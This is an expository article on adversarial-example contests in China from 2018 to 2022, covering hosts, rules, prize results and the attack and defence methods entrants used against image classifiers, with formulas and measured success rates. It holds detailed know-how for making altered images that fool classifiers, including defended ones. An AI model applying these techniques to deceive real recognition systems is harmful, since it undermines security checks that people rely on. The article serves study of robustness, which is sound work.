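# Adversarial attack and defence competitions hosted in China, 2018 to 2022

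## What the contests were and the methods they started from

Between 2018 and 2022, companies and universities in China ran a series of public contests about a weakness of image classifiers, the programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. The pixels of a photograph can be altered so that a classifier gives the wrong label but people still recognise what the photograph shows. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Teams made adversarial examples in some contest tracks and built classifiers to label them correctly in others.

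### Hosts, motives and rules

The first of these contests came from GeekPwn, a hacking event that Wang Qi, chief executive of the security company KEEN, founded in 2014. Its contestants usually broke into phones, door locks and other devices. At the 2016 event Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain showed the audience a picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon after he altered it slightly. Two years later GeekPwn launched the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) with Goodfellow, his colleague Alexey Kurakin and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. GeekPwn (2018) said that face recognition was spreading in phones, airports and door locks, and that it wanted to find the weaknesses beforehand. Teams could enter the online contest from 10 May to 31 August 2018, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018* (2018). GeekPwn also held live rounds. In the first, in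 Las Vegas, six teams attacked one another's classifiers, according to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018). All three accounts are publicity (GeekPwn paid for the TechNode article), so they are better evidence for dates and rules than for how much the event mattered.

Alibaba followed in 2019 with a challenge at IJCAI-19, an artificial intelligence conference in Macao. Alibaba (2019) wrote that no earlier contest had used pictures from online shopping, and promised entrants 110,000 product photographs in 110 categories. IJCAI (2019) scheduled the closing session for 15 August. The challenge ran on Tianchi, Alibaba's platform for data contests. Tianchi also hosted the Security AI Challenger Program, a longer series that Alibaba Security organised with Tsinghua University. The hosts called for "Challengers" to test models that handle text, images, video and audio (Tianchi, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*,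 2021).

The sixth phase of that programme had two tracks, both attached to the computer vision conference CVPR 2021. For one, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, wanted stronger attacks because incomplete or incorrect testing had made weak defences look strong. For the other, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, argued that a real attacker has no reason to keep changes to an image small. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)*, described another contest at the end of 2022.

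In the table below, a non-targeted attack is meant to cause any wrong label, and a targeted attack is meant to cause a specific wrong label. Attackers with white-box access can see the target model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the result, while attackers with black-box access cannot.

| Contest | Host | Task | Access to the target | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAD online, 2018 | GeekPwn | Non-targeted attack, targeted attack, defence | Black-box: unknown classifiers | Share of images on which an attack beats the submitted defences, or a defence withstands the attacks |
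| CAAD live rounds, August and October 2018 | GeekPwn | Attack rival teams' classifiers and defend one's own | Rivals matched at random on the spot (Las Vegas) | Deceiving the rival's classifier |
| IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge, 2019 | Alibaba | Non-targeted attack, targeted attack, defence, on product photographs | No terms in Alibaba's proposal | A wrong label, the chosen wrong label or, for defences, the right label |
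| CVPR 2021 white-box contest | Tsinghua's TSAIL group and Alibaba Security | Write one general attack on adversarially trained classifiers | White-box, through the models' raw class scores | Average misclassification rate across the defences |
| CVPR 2021 unrestricted contest, January to April 2021 | Alibaba Security and Tsinghua | Alter photographs with no fixed limit on the change | Black-box, with five submissions a day | Automatic score, then human judges of meaning and image quality |

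CAAD copied its format from a contest that Google Brain ran at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explained that they chose a contest over an ordinary benchmark because a researcher who proposes a defence normally also picks the attacks that test it. A good result may then only mean that nobody has yet tried the right attack. In a contest, independent teams have a reason to look for it. Kurakin and colleagues regarded a contest as a weaker test than a mathematical proof of robustness, but much closer to real life than a self-test.

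Some of the same people were also involved in several contests. Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu of Tsinghua belonged to TSAIL, the team that won all three tracks in 2017. Zhu advised CAAD in 2018 while TSAIL competed in it, and both helped organise the CVPR 2021 contests.

### Budgets, access and transfer

An image file usually stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that each value may change. With ε = 16, a value of 100 may become anything from 84 to 116. At NIPS 2017 the organisers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 images, and reduced any larger change to ε. Unrestricted adversarial examples have no such limit, but people must still see the same object in the image.

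Some black-box attackers can send images to the target model and observe its outputs, and with enough outputs they can train a copy of it. Attackers at NIPS 2017 could not query the target, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes to an image on a model they have, called the surrogate, and sends the finished image to the hidden target. According to Kurakin and colleagues, anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data. Over the following years, contestants put much of their effort into raising that share.

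### From one step to many

Nearly all the attacks in these contests use the gradient of a loss. The loss J(x, y) grows as the classifier gives a lower probability to y, the true label of image x. Its gradient ∇J has one entry for each colour value in the image, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

Suppose the attacker changes the image by a small amount δ. To a first approximation the loss becomes

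J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient entry for colour value i. The budget requires every δᵢ to lie between −ε and +ε. Each term of the sum depends on one colour value only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately: δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A typical classifier of the period took images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so changes too small to notice at any one pixel can together raise the loss a lot.

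The approximation holds only close to the original image. At the edge of a large budget the gradient may point somewhere else, and the single big step then misses. The iterative attack therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Clip moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. A targeted attacker replaces the true label with the chosen one and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget. Kurakin and colleagues disliked the name, since the plain iterative attack also follows the gradient and projects back.

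More steps make the attack stronger against the surrogate, the model that supplies the gradients, but often weaker against a hidden model. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) attributes this to underfitting and overfitting. The one-step attack underfits the surrogate because it extends a linear approximation too far. The iterative attack follows every local change in the gradient and overfits, so its result depends on peculiarities of that one model.

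### Momentum, with one pixel worked through

TSAIL's answer in 2017 was to keep a running sum of past gradients and to step along the sign of the sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The sum starts at g₀ = 0. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous sum is kept at each step, and TSAIL used 1.0, which keeps all of it. TSAIL divided each gradient by the total of its absolute entries over the whole image because the gradient's size varied between steps. With T steps, α = ε/T, so the steps add up to at most ε and the attacker only needs to keep the pixels within the valid range.

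With ε = 16 and ten steps, α is 1.6. This example follows one colour value that starts at 100, using invented gradient figures. At the first step, its gradient entry is +0.002 and the absolute entries over the whole image total 20. The normalised entry and the running sum are both +0.0001, so the value rises to 101.6. At the second step, the entry has changed sign to −0.02 and the total has grown to 400, so the normalised entry is −0.00005. The running sum is still positive, at 0.0001 − 0.00005 = +0.00005, so the value rises again, to 103.2.

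Without momentum, the second step would have followed the new negative sign and brought the value back to 100. The same would have happened without normalisation, because 0.002 − 0.02 is negative. The second gradient would have outweighed the first only because all the gradients were larger at that step. Momentum carries the image past small reversals in the gradient, and TSAIL credited it with keeping the attack out of poor local optima that do not transfer to other models.

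### Attacking several surrogates at once

The other remedy for overfitting is to attack several surrogate models together. One model's gradient mixes directions that would mislead most classifiers with directions that mislead only that model. If an altered image misleads eight different models, its changes probably lie mostly in the shared directions, so it is more likely to mislead a ninth.

TSAIL combined the models through their logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The combined model is f(x) = Σₖ wₖfₖ(x), where the weights wₖ add up to one, and the attacker runs the momentum attack on f as if it were a single network. For the non-targeted track, TSAIL used ten steps and, judging by the published weights, eight models, one of which had a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

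FatFingers, the team in third place in the targeted track, compared averaging the models' probabilities with averaging their losses, and found that averaging losses reached the chosen label more often at a given number of steps. Suppose a targeted attack has brought the chosen label to a probability of 0.9 on one surrogate and only 0.001 on another. Averaging the probabilities gives a loss of about 0.80, and raising the second model's probability tenfold, to 0.01, lowers the loss only to 0.79. Averaging the losses gives 3.51, and the same change lowers it to 2.36. Averaging losses therefore gives the attacker a strong gradient towards fooling the second model.

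Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, tested how well his attack transferred to models he had held out. He attacked an ensemble of seven surrogates with ε = 16 on 18,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. The attack succeeded on 96.74% of images against one of the surrogates, Inception V3, and on 91.69% against the held-out Inception V4. Against two held-out models with adversarial training, it succeeded on 62.76% and 58.11%. Huang also applied small random distortions to the images while computing gradients, so these results cannot be attributed to the ensemble alone. The rules allowed 500 seconds per 100 images, so each added surrogate left time for fewer steps.

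Targeted attacks hardly transferred between models. TSAIL saw no transfer in its own tests, so it aimed at the public models that defenders were likely to use. It still won the targeted track with a score of 0.402, compared with 0.782 for its non-targeted attack. A score of 1 means success on every image against every defence. Every targeted entry scored zero against at least one defence.

### Adversarial training

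In adversarial training, the defender runs an attack on the current model for each batch of training images, adds the altered images to the batch or replaces the originals with them, and adjusts the model's weights so that it labels the altered images correctly. In 2018, Sharma and colleagues described this as the one defence that had held up over time, and in 2021 Dong and colleagues called it "arguably the most effective approach".

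Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and most contestants did not have enough computing power to do it on ImageNet. A model may resist the attack used in training but fail against other attacks, or against changes outside the training budget. Training can also produce gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker while the boundaries between classes stay roughly where they were. Such a model looks robust under white-box attack but fails against images computed on a surrogate. Ensemble adversarial training largely avoids this by drawing the training attacks from several other models, and the public models trained that way became standard in contest entries for both attackers and defenders.

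### What the 2018 entrants inherited

The NIPS 2017 rules required entrants to publish their code, so CAAD's contestants in 2018 started with working versions of the best earlier entries, including the momentum attack and the two leading defences. CAAD's rules were nearly identical to those of 2017, and the main changes were a larger perturbation budget and less computing time.

TSAIL's winning defence was the guided denoiser, a network that cleans the image before the classifier receives it. It estimates the adversarial noise and subtracts it. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, but small leftover errors grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. TSAIL therefore trained its denoiser to reduce the difference between the classifier's internal responses to the two images:

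L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned image, and f is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. About 20,000 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each class, were enough for the training set.

The runner-up, a team led by Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University, put random resizing and padding in front of a public classifier with ensemble adversarial training, and did no new training. The program enlarges each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position on a blank 331-pixel square. An image resized to 320 pixels has 144 possible positions. The program averages the classifier's predictions over 30 of these random versions. The team reasoned that a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions loses its effect when the positions shift. The same classifier scored 0.773 without the random layers and 0.924 with them.

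These scores are averages over all the attacks in the contest. TSAIL's defence labelled 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly overall, but only 11.8% under the attack that hurt it most. For Xie's team, the figures were 92.4% and 25.2%. The attackers had no access to either defence when they built their entries.

Both defences later failed under white-box attack, as Sharma and colleagues noted in 2018, citing other researchers' tests. An attacker with access to the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as one network and compute gradients through both. Xie's team had tested random resizing against attackers who knew about the random layers and reported that they could not break the defence completely, but it failed in the later tests. An attacker can largely cancel the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

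## GeekPwn 2018: the attack tracks

GeekPwn reported in its November 2018 results that nearly a hundred teams had entered CAAD's online contest, which it had launched with Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song.

TechNode had advertised $100,000 in prizes. The top five teams in each attack track were:

| Place | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Prize in each track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | $16,000 |
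| 2 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | $9,000 |
| 3 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | $6,000 |
| 4 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | $1,000 |
| 5 | Teaflow | RNG | $1,000 |

The winning team was Yash Sharma, then a research intern at the Canadian laboratory Borealis AI; Tien-Dung Le, a data scientist; and Moustafa Alzantot, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles. They also came third in the defence track. GeekPwn wrote that they received another $38,000 in special awards, but this equals the prize money for two first places and a third place, so GeekPwn probably counted the same money twice.

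GeekPwn announced places but not scores. The success rates below are unofficial figures that the teams measured themselves, mostly on the 1,000 practice images that entrants received. They show how the methods compare under the teams' test conditions.

### A larger budget and less time

The changes to the 2017 budget and time limit were large ones.

| | NIPS 2017 | CAAD 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 4, 8, 12 or 16, drawn at random for each batch | 32 for every image, announced in advance |
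| Time limit | 500 seconds for 100 images | 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images |
| Time per image | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Graphics card | Nvidia Tesla K80 | Nvidia Tesla P100 |

A budget of 32 made the attacker's task easier by letting each colour value move within a range that covers a quarter of the scale. However, the time limit made the task harder. Although the P100 is the faster card, Sharma and colleagues estimated that entries had to process images nearly five times as fast as in 2017.

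The time limit most restricted attacks that compute gradients for every image. TSAIL's winning momentum attack of 2017, with ten steps and eight surrogates, needed 80 gradient computations per image and used a median of 423 of the 500 seconds allowed per batch. To fit it into the 2018 limit, Sharma and colleagues kept all eight surrogates and cut the steps from ten to seven. They cut steps rather than surrogates because non-targeted attacks transfer readily when the set of surrogates is large. They entered this version in a development round, with the perturbation budget raised to 32, and it came seventh, which would not have won a prize.

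### Training the attack in advance

An attacker can get around the time limit by doing the heavy computation before the contest. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017), a paper from Google, had proposed a way to do this. An adversarial transformation network is a neural network that takes an image and produces an altered version of it. The attacker trains it once, against one or more classifiers, and then needs only a single pass through the network for each new image.

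Baluja and Fischer trained the network g, with weights θ, to minimise

Σᵢ [ β · L_X(g(xᵢ), xᵢ) + L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), f(xᵢ)) ]

over many training images xᵢ. The first term grows as the altered image departs from the original. The second compares the output of the classifier f on the altered image with the output that the attacker wants, which is the original list of class probabilities with the chosen class raised to the top. The weight β sets how much the attacker cares about a faithful image. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout, and only θ changes.

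They tested the idea mainly on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. As they lowered β from 0.010 to 0.001, one network design's success rate rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. The attacks transferred poorly, with one network reaching the chosen label on 82.5% of images against the classifier it was trained on but only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other digit classifiers.

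Team iwiwi, three researchers at the company Preferred Networks, turned the method into a serious contest entry for the non-targeted track in 2017. Kurakin and colleagues describe four changes:

- iwiwi's network could not exceed the budget at all, because its last layer produced only changes between −ε and +ε. Baluja and Fischer had merely penalised large changes.
- The team trained the network against eight classifiers together, four of them with some form of adversarial training, and maximised the sum of their losses.
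- The network produced 13 different sets of changes for each image, one for every whole-number budget from 4 to 16, so that it could learn a suitable pattern for each.
- It received a gradient from one strong public classifier along with the image, as a hint about which pixels mattered.

Because of the hint, iwiwi's attack still needed one gradient per image, compared with TSAIL's 80. Its median time was 76 seconds per 100 images, fast enough that it would have met the 2018 limit even on the slower 2017 card. It finished fourth with a score of 0.769, against 0.782 for TSAIL. It also came first in an unofficial ranking, which the team said showed the attack's strength against the better defences.

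The network wiped out fine texture in the images and drew patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces, and classifiers then labelled the pictures "jigsaw puzzle" regardless of what they showed. An attack transfers easily when many classifiers give the same wrong label.

### The non-targeted winner

Sharma and colleagues took an adversarial transformation network trained for budgets up to 16, ran it at 16, and doubled the changes it produced:

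x′ = x + 2 · a(x)

where a(x) is the network's output. If the network raised a colour value by 12, the submitted image raised it by 24, and no value moved by more than 32. Nothing in the network had to change. Doubling works for a non-targeted attack because a larger change in a harmful direction usually does more harm, and any wrong label counts. The team did not expect it to work for a targeted attack, in which the changes must lead to one particular label.

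The network was probably iwiwi's. The team had published its code as *nips17 adversarial attack* and offered the trained network for download. Sharma and colleagues wrote that they lacked the resources to train a targeted network themselves, and their non-targeted network also produced the label "jigsaw puzzle". If they did use iwiwi's network, the best non-targeted attack of 2018 was the fourth-best of 2017 at double strength.

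The team compared it with weaker attacks on the 1,000 practice images. Each figure is the share of images that the classifier labelled wrongly.

| Attack | Inception V3 | Inception ResNet V2, ensemble adversarial training | NASNet | Guided denoiser | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| One gradient step on one surrogate | 72.8% | 15.2% | 33.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% |
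| Momentum, eight surrogates, seven steps | 100% | 98.5% | 92.9% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Transformation network, doubled | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last two columns show the defences that placed first and second in 2017. The momentum attack had failed against each of them on about three images in ten, but the transformation network succeeded on almost every image.

These columns are a weaker test of transfer than they look. Both of the stronger attacks used the first two classifiers as surrogates. The random resizing defence uses the second as its classifier, and two of the guided denoiser's four classifiers were also surrogates. Only NASNet, a newer network designed by automated search, had no part in either attack, and the gap there was smaller, at 100% against 92.9%. The comparison between the two attacks is still fair, since the overlap helped both.

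The team also tried two harsher defences of its own, which discard much of the image before classifying it. One still mislabelled 98.0% of the transformed images. The other mislabelled 66.7% of them, compared with 60.8% for the momentum attack, but it also mislabelled 22.2% of unaltered images.

### A second group with transformation networks

Xiaoyi Dong, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) described two more non-targeted entries of the same kind in *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* (2018). They reported that one placed second, under the team name Hooin Zira, and the other third, under the name DLight. GeekPwn's list has Labmem2018 second and TSAIL third. Labmem2018 could be Hooin Zira under another name, but TSAIL is the Tsinghua group, so the two accounts conflict on third place. GeekPwn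 also lists a team called dlight, with members from SenseTime, in fourth place in the defence track.

The USTC group trained its own networks, and its tests help explain why the approach did so well. The DLight entry worked on a classifier's internal responses, the numbers it computes just before its final layers. The loss was

l = 1 − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁

where f gives those responses, so that training pushed the responses to the altered image x′ away from the responses to the original x. TSAIL's guided denoiser had been trained to make much the same difference small.

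The Hooin Zira entry calculated its loss from the classifier's two highest probabilities. While the original label leads, the loss is its lead over the runner-up. Once a wrong label leads, the loss is minus that label's lead. Suppose a classifier gives "panda" 0.7 and "gibbon" 0.2. The loss is 0.5. If the entry's network alters the image so that "gibbon" gets 0.6 and "panda" 0.3, the loss falls to −0.3, and further training widens the lead of "gibbon".

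With several surrogates, the network could keep lowering such a loss by fooling the easiest one more thoroughly. The group therefore set a floor of −0.9 on the loss for each surrogate. If a wrong label scores 0.96 and the runner-up 0.02, the loss would be −0.94, which is below the floor, so that surrogate stops contributing a gradient. Training then concentrates on the surrogates whose loss is still above the floor.

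During training, the group also added random noise to each altered image before the surrogate classified it. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, with Inception V3 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16. The average covers seven classifiers that the attacker had not used.

| Attack | Average over seven hidden classifiers | Two hidden Inception V3 models with ensemble adversarial training |
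|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 31% | 13% and 11% |
| Network, internal-response loss, with noise | 55% | 30% and 29% |
| Network, probability loss, without noise | 82% | 58% and 47% |
| Network, probability loss, with noise | 90% | 83% and 80% |

Noise made little difference to ordinary classifiers but a large difference to the two adversarially trained ones. Two more complex versions, which sometimes replaced the noise with a small filter network, did no better than skipping the step.

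Dong, Zhang and Yu found that resizing the images weakened the better network's attack. When they enlarged each image to 399 pixels a side, shrank it to 199 and returned it to 299, the network's fooling rate on Inception ResNet V2 fell from 93% to 34%, while the momentum attack's fell only from 38% to 25%. The network also did badly at perturbation budgets of 2, 4 and 6, and beat the momentum attack on a hidden classifier only at budgets above 8. A contest with a budget of 32 suited transformation networks far better than the 2017 contest, which had budgets as low as 4.

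For the contest, they trained both networks on ten surrogates. They reported that the better network fooled two classifiers 99.8% and 99.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% and 94.9% for TSAIL's 2017 attack. Both classifiers were among the ten surrogates, so these figures provide little evidence of transfer. The tests with a single surrogate provide better evidence.

### Targeted attacks and the surrogates that defenders used

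Targeted attacks still hardly transferred between models in 2018, so entrants kept guessing which public classifiers the defenders would use. Because the time limit was shorter, an attack using a full set of surrogates had time for only 10 steps, down from 20.

The fifth-placed entry, by team RNG, stayed with this approach. In *Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, Jiayang Liu, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu (2018) attacked six surrogates and averaged their losses. At each step the program could skip any surrogate whose loss was already small, saving computation for those that had not yet given the chosen label. FatFingers had done the same in 2017, with matching formulas. Liu and colleagues published a plot of the attack's progress against three classifiers but no measurement of transfer. The entry won $1,000 in the targeted track.

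Sharma and colleagues wanted attacks that transferred well to other models, but no pretrained transformation network existed for targeted attacks. So they returned to TSAIL's momentum attack and tested adding random resizing and gradient smoothing.

### Random resizing inside the attack

Cihang Xie had meanwhile used the random resizing from his team's 2017 defence in an attack. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) drew an analogy with training. Developers commonly train classifiers on resized, cropped and rotated copies of images to prevent overfitting, and an attack that overfits its surrogate might benefit from the same transformations.

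At each step, with probability p, the program resizes and pads the current image as the defence did, here to between 299 and 329 pixels a side on a square of 330. With probability 1 − p it leaves the image as it is. Calling this operation T, the momentum update becomes

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(T(xₜ; p), y) / ‖∇J(T(xₜ; p), y)‖₁

Resizing is differentiable, so the program can backpropagate through it to the pixels of the unresized image and then take the usual step. The changing sizes and positions make it harder for the attack to exploit quirks of the surrogate. With p = 0 the method is the plain momentum attack. Raising p improves transfer but lowers success on the surrogate. The group also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding transferred best.

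On 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 15, a plain iterative non-targeted attack computed on Inception V3 fooled the hidden Inception V4 14.8% of the time. The rate was 35.5% with random resizing, 36.6% with momentum and 63.9% with both, so the two additions evidently helped in different ways. Adversarially trained targets remained hard to fool. The combined attack fooled the strongest of them 7.0% of the time when computed on one surrogate model and 39.4% when computed on six.

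Xie and colleagues also reran the 2017 contest on a small scale, with TSAIL's eight surrogates, three leading defences and three undefended or publicly available classifiers. The average success rate rose from 66.4% for momentum alone to 73.0% with resizing added. The average for the three defences is more useful, because all three classifiers were among the surrogates and success on them fell slightly. Against the defences alone, the average rose from about 36% to 51%. The rate rose from 45.7% to 69.8% against Xie's own resizing defence, which the attack imitates. The third-placed defence used JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, and the rate against it still rose from 46.6% to 64.4%. The smallest rise was against the guided denoiser, from 14.9% to 20.0%.

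The benefit may depend on the surrogate model. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the method can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

All of Xie's tests were non-targeted. In 2017, Sangxia Huang found that random distortions severely reduced the success of targeted attacks, even on his own surrogates, so he left the distortions out of his targeted entry. Tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that he used too few steps.

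### Smoothing the gradient

Their second addition was to smooth the gradient with a Gaussian filter. The filter replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of the entries around it, giving nearer ones more weight, so neighbouring pixels tend to move in the same direction. Smoothing takes almost no computation compared with calculating the gradient.

The table gives the share of the 1,000 practice images that received the chosen label. Inception V3 and Inception ResNet V2 were surrogates, and NASNet was not.

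| Attack | Steps | Inception V3 | Inception ResNet V2, ensemble adversarial training | NASNet | Guided denoiser | Random resizing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100% | 96.4% | 0.52% | 0% | 0.84% |
| Momentum + resizing | 10 | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| Momentum + resizing | 100 | 97.4% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 16.2% | 46.4% |
| Momentum + resizing | 1,000 | 100% | 91.7% | 71.5% | 68.9% | 90.5% |
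| Momentum | 10 | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Momentum + smoothing | 10 | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| Momentum + smoothing + resizing | 10 | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the first row, the momentum attack ran for a hundred times as many steps as the rules allowed. It produced the chosen label on almost every image for its surrogate models but on about one image in 200 for NASNet, so lack of time was not the reason targeted attacks had failed to transfer.

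Random resizing changed that, provided the attack had enough steps. After 1,000 steps, the attack reached 71.5% success on NASNet. After ten, it reached 0.86% and had also lost most of its success on the adversarially trained surrogate. Each step follows the gradient for a different random version of the image, and ten steps were apparently too few to find changes that produce the chosen label in most versions. The figures for the random resizing defence should be discounted, because the attack uses the same operation and the defence's classifier was one of its surrogates.

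Smoothing worked within the time limit. In ten steps it raised the success rate from 0.12% to 29.6% on NASNet and from zero to 62.9% on the guided denoiser. Resizing needed nearly 1,000 steps to match the guided denoiser result. Adding resizing to smoothing raised the NASNet rate to 45.9% but made almost no difference on the guided denoiser. Success on the adversarially trained surrogate fell to 72.7%, from 87.4% for momentum alone, a drop the team called insignificant. No ten-step attack exceeded 0.15% against the team's two harsher defences, so the targeted attack remained much easier to stop than the non-targeted one.

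Sharma and colleagues could not explain why smoothing helped so much, and recommended it for further study. Contestants had already used it in 2017. In *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, toshi-k describes a non-targeted entry that smoothed the gradient spatially and took 15 steps on three surrogates. It came fifth, but it succeeded on 33.2% of images against the defence that resisted it best, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's winning attack on the same measure. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the 2017 defence track by smoothing the image itself, reported that smoothed adversarial examples could beat such defences at rates of 50% to 60%. The 2018 tests added a comparison of attacks that differed only in smoothing, and showed its effect on targeted attacks.

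The winning targeted entry differed slightly from the versions in the table. The team replaced the surrogates with the five publicly released adversarially trained classifiers, guessing that few defenders would rely on the ordinary Inception V3. It also applied random resizing at only half of the steps, to recover some of the success lost on the surrogates. The team published no separate measurements of this final version. ysharma1126 released the code for all the team's entries on GitHub, along with the trained networks they needed.

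## Why smoothing the gradient made attacks transfer, 2018 to 2021

In the paper on their CAAD win, Sharma and colleagues called the effect of gradient smoothing "not well-understood". They had tried it in the hope that a smoothed gradient would depend less on the surrogates and, ideally, point towards features a person would also notice. Over the next three years researchers offered two explanations, one based on where things lie in the image and the other on how coarse the perturbation is. Later work also questioned whether ten steps were enough to compare targeted attacks.

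### Attacking shifted copies of an image

TSAIL, the Tsinghua group, gave the first explanation in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019). The group mapped the parts of an image that different classifiers rely on. Three normally trained classifiers relied on similar parts, but four defended ones relied on different parts. A perturbation made for one normal classifier is closely tied to the regions that classifier uses, so it may do little to a defended one. The group therefore looked for a single perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image.

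Let Tᵢⱼ(x) be the image x moved by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. The attacker maximises

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

within the usual budget. The shifts run from −k to k, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to one. With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so every step of the attack would need 225 gradients. The group reduced this to one gradient as follows:

1. To get the gradient for one copy, compute the gradient on the shifted image and move the result back by the same distance.
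2. Assume that the gradient on the shifted image is nearly the same, pixel for pixel, as the gradient on the original image. One gradient then serves for all 225 copies.
3. Move that gradient by each of the shifts and add up the results with their weights. This is the same as convolving the gradient with a kernel W, a 15 × 15 grid of the weights.

The one-step version of the attack is then

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x, y))

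where ∗ stands for convolution. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the smoothing that the CAAD winners had used.

In an invented row of gradient entries, 3, −1, 4, 2 and −2, smoothing changes the sign of the second entry. Suppose that the image may shift by one pixel either way, with a weight of 0.5 for the unshifted copy and 0.25 for each shifted one. The shifted copies contribute the entries on either side, 3 and 4, so the second entry becomes 0.25 · 3 + 0.5 · (−1) + 0.25 · 4 = 1.25. The attack now raises this colour value together with its neighbours. The third and fourth entries become 2.25 and 1.5. If the second entry had been −10, the sum would have been −3.25 and the sign would have stayed negative.

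Dong (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, wrote out the version with momentum. It smooths each gradient first and then normalises it:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y)) / ‖W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

The weak point of the derivation is its second step, which assumes that the gradient stays in place while the image moves. The group justified this by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which recognise an object wherever it lies in the picture. But translation invariance is a different property. If shifting an image left the loss exactly unchanged, every term J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) would equal J(x, y), so the weighted sum would be the ordinary loss and its gradient would be the ordinary gradient, with no smoothing.

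Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four classifiers varied smoothly, but they did not report the same check for the gradients. The main evidence for the kernel is therefore how well the attack worked.

### Results against eight defences

The group tested non-targeted attacks with ε = 16 on the 1,000 practice images from NIPS 2017. All attacks used ten steps except the one-step attack. The surrogates were four normally trained classifiers. The table gives the share of images that each defence misclassified, and the last column is the average over all eight defences tested.

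| Attack | Inception ResNet V2, ensemble adversarial training | Guided denoiser | Random resizing defence | JPEG compression | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 13.4% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| One step + smoothing | 31.6% | 29.9% | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.0% |
| Momentum | 32.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 67.7% | 45.6% |
| Momentum + smoothing | 69.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
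| Random resizing attack | 45.9% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 82.5% | 61.9% |
| Random resizing attack + smoothing | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 82.0% |

This is a cleaner test of transfer than the CAAD winners' tables, because no surrogate was a defended classifier. However, the three adversarially trained targets use the same architectures as two of the surrogates. The 82% average also depends on attacking four surrogates together. With Inception V3 as the only surrogate, the same attack fooled each of the eight defences between 36.8% and 47.1% of the time.

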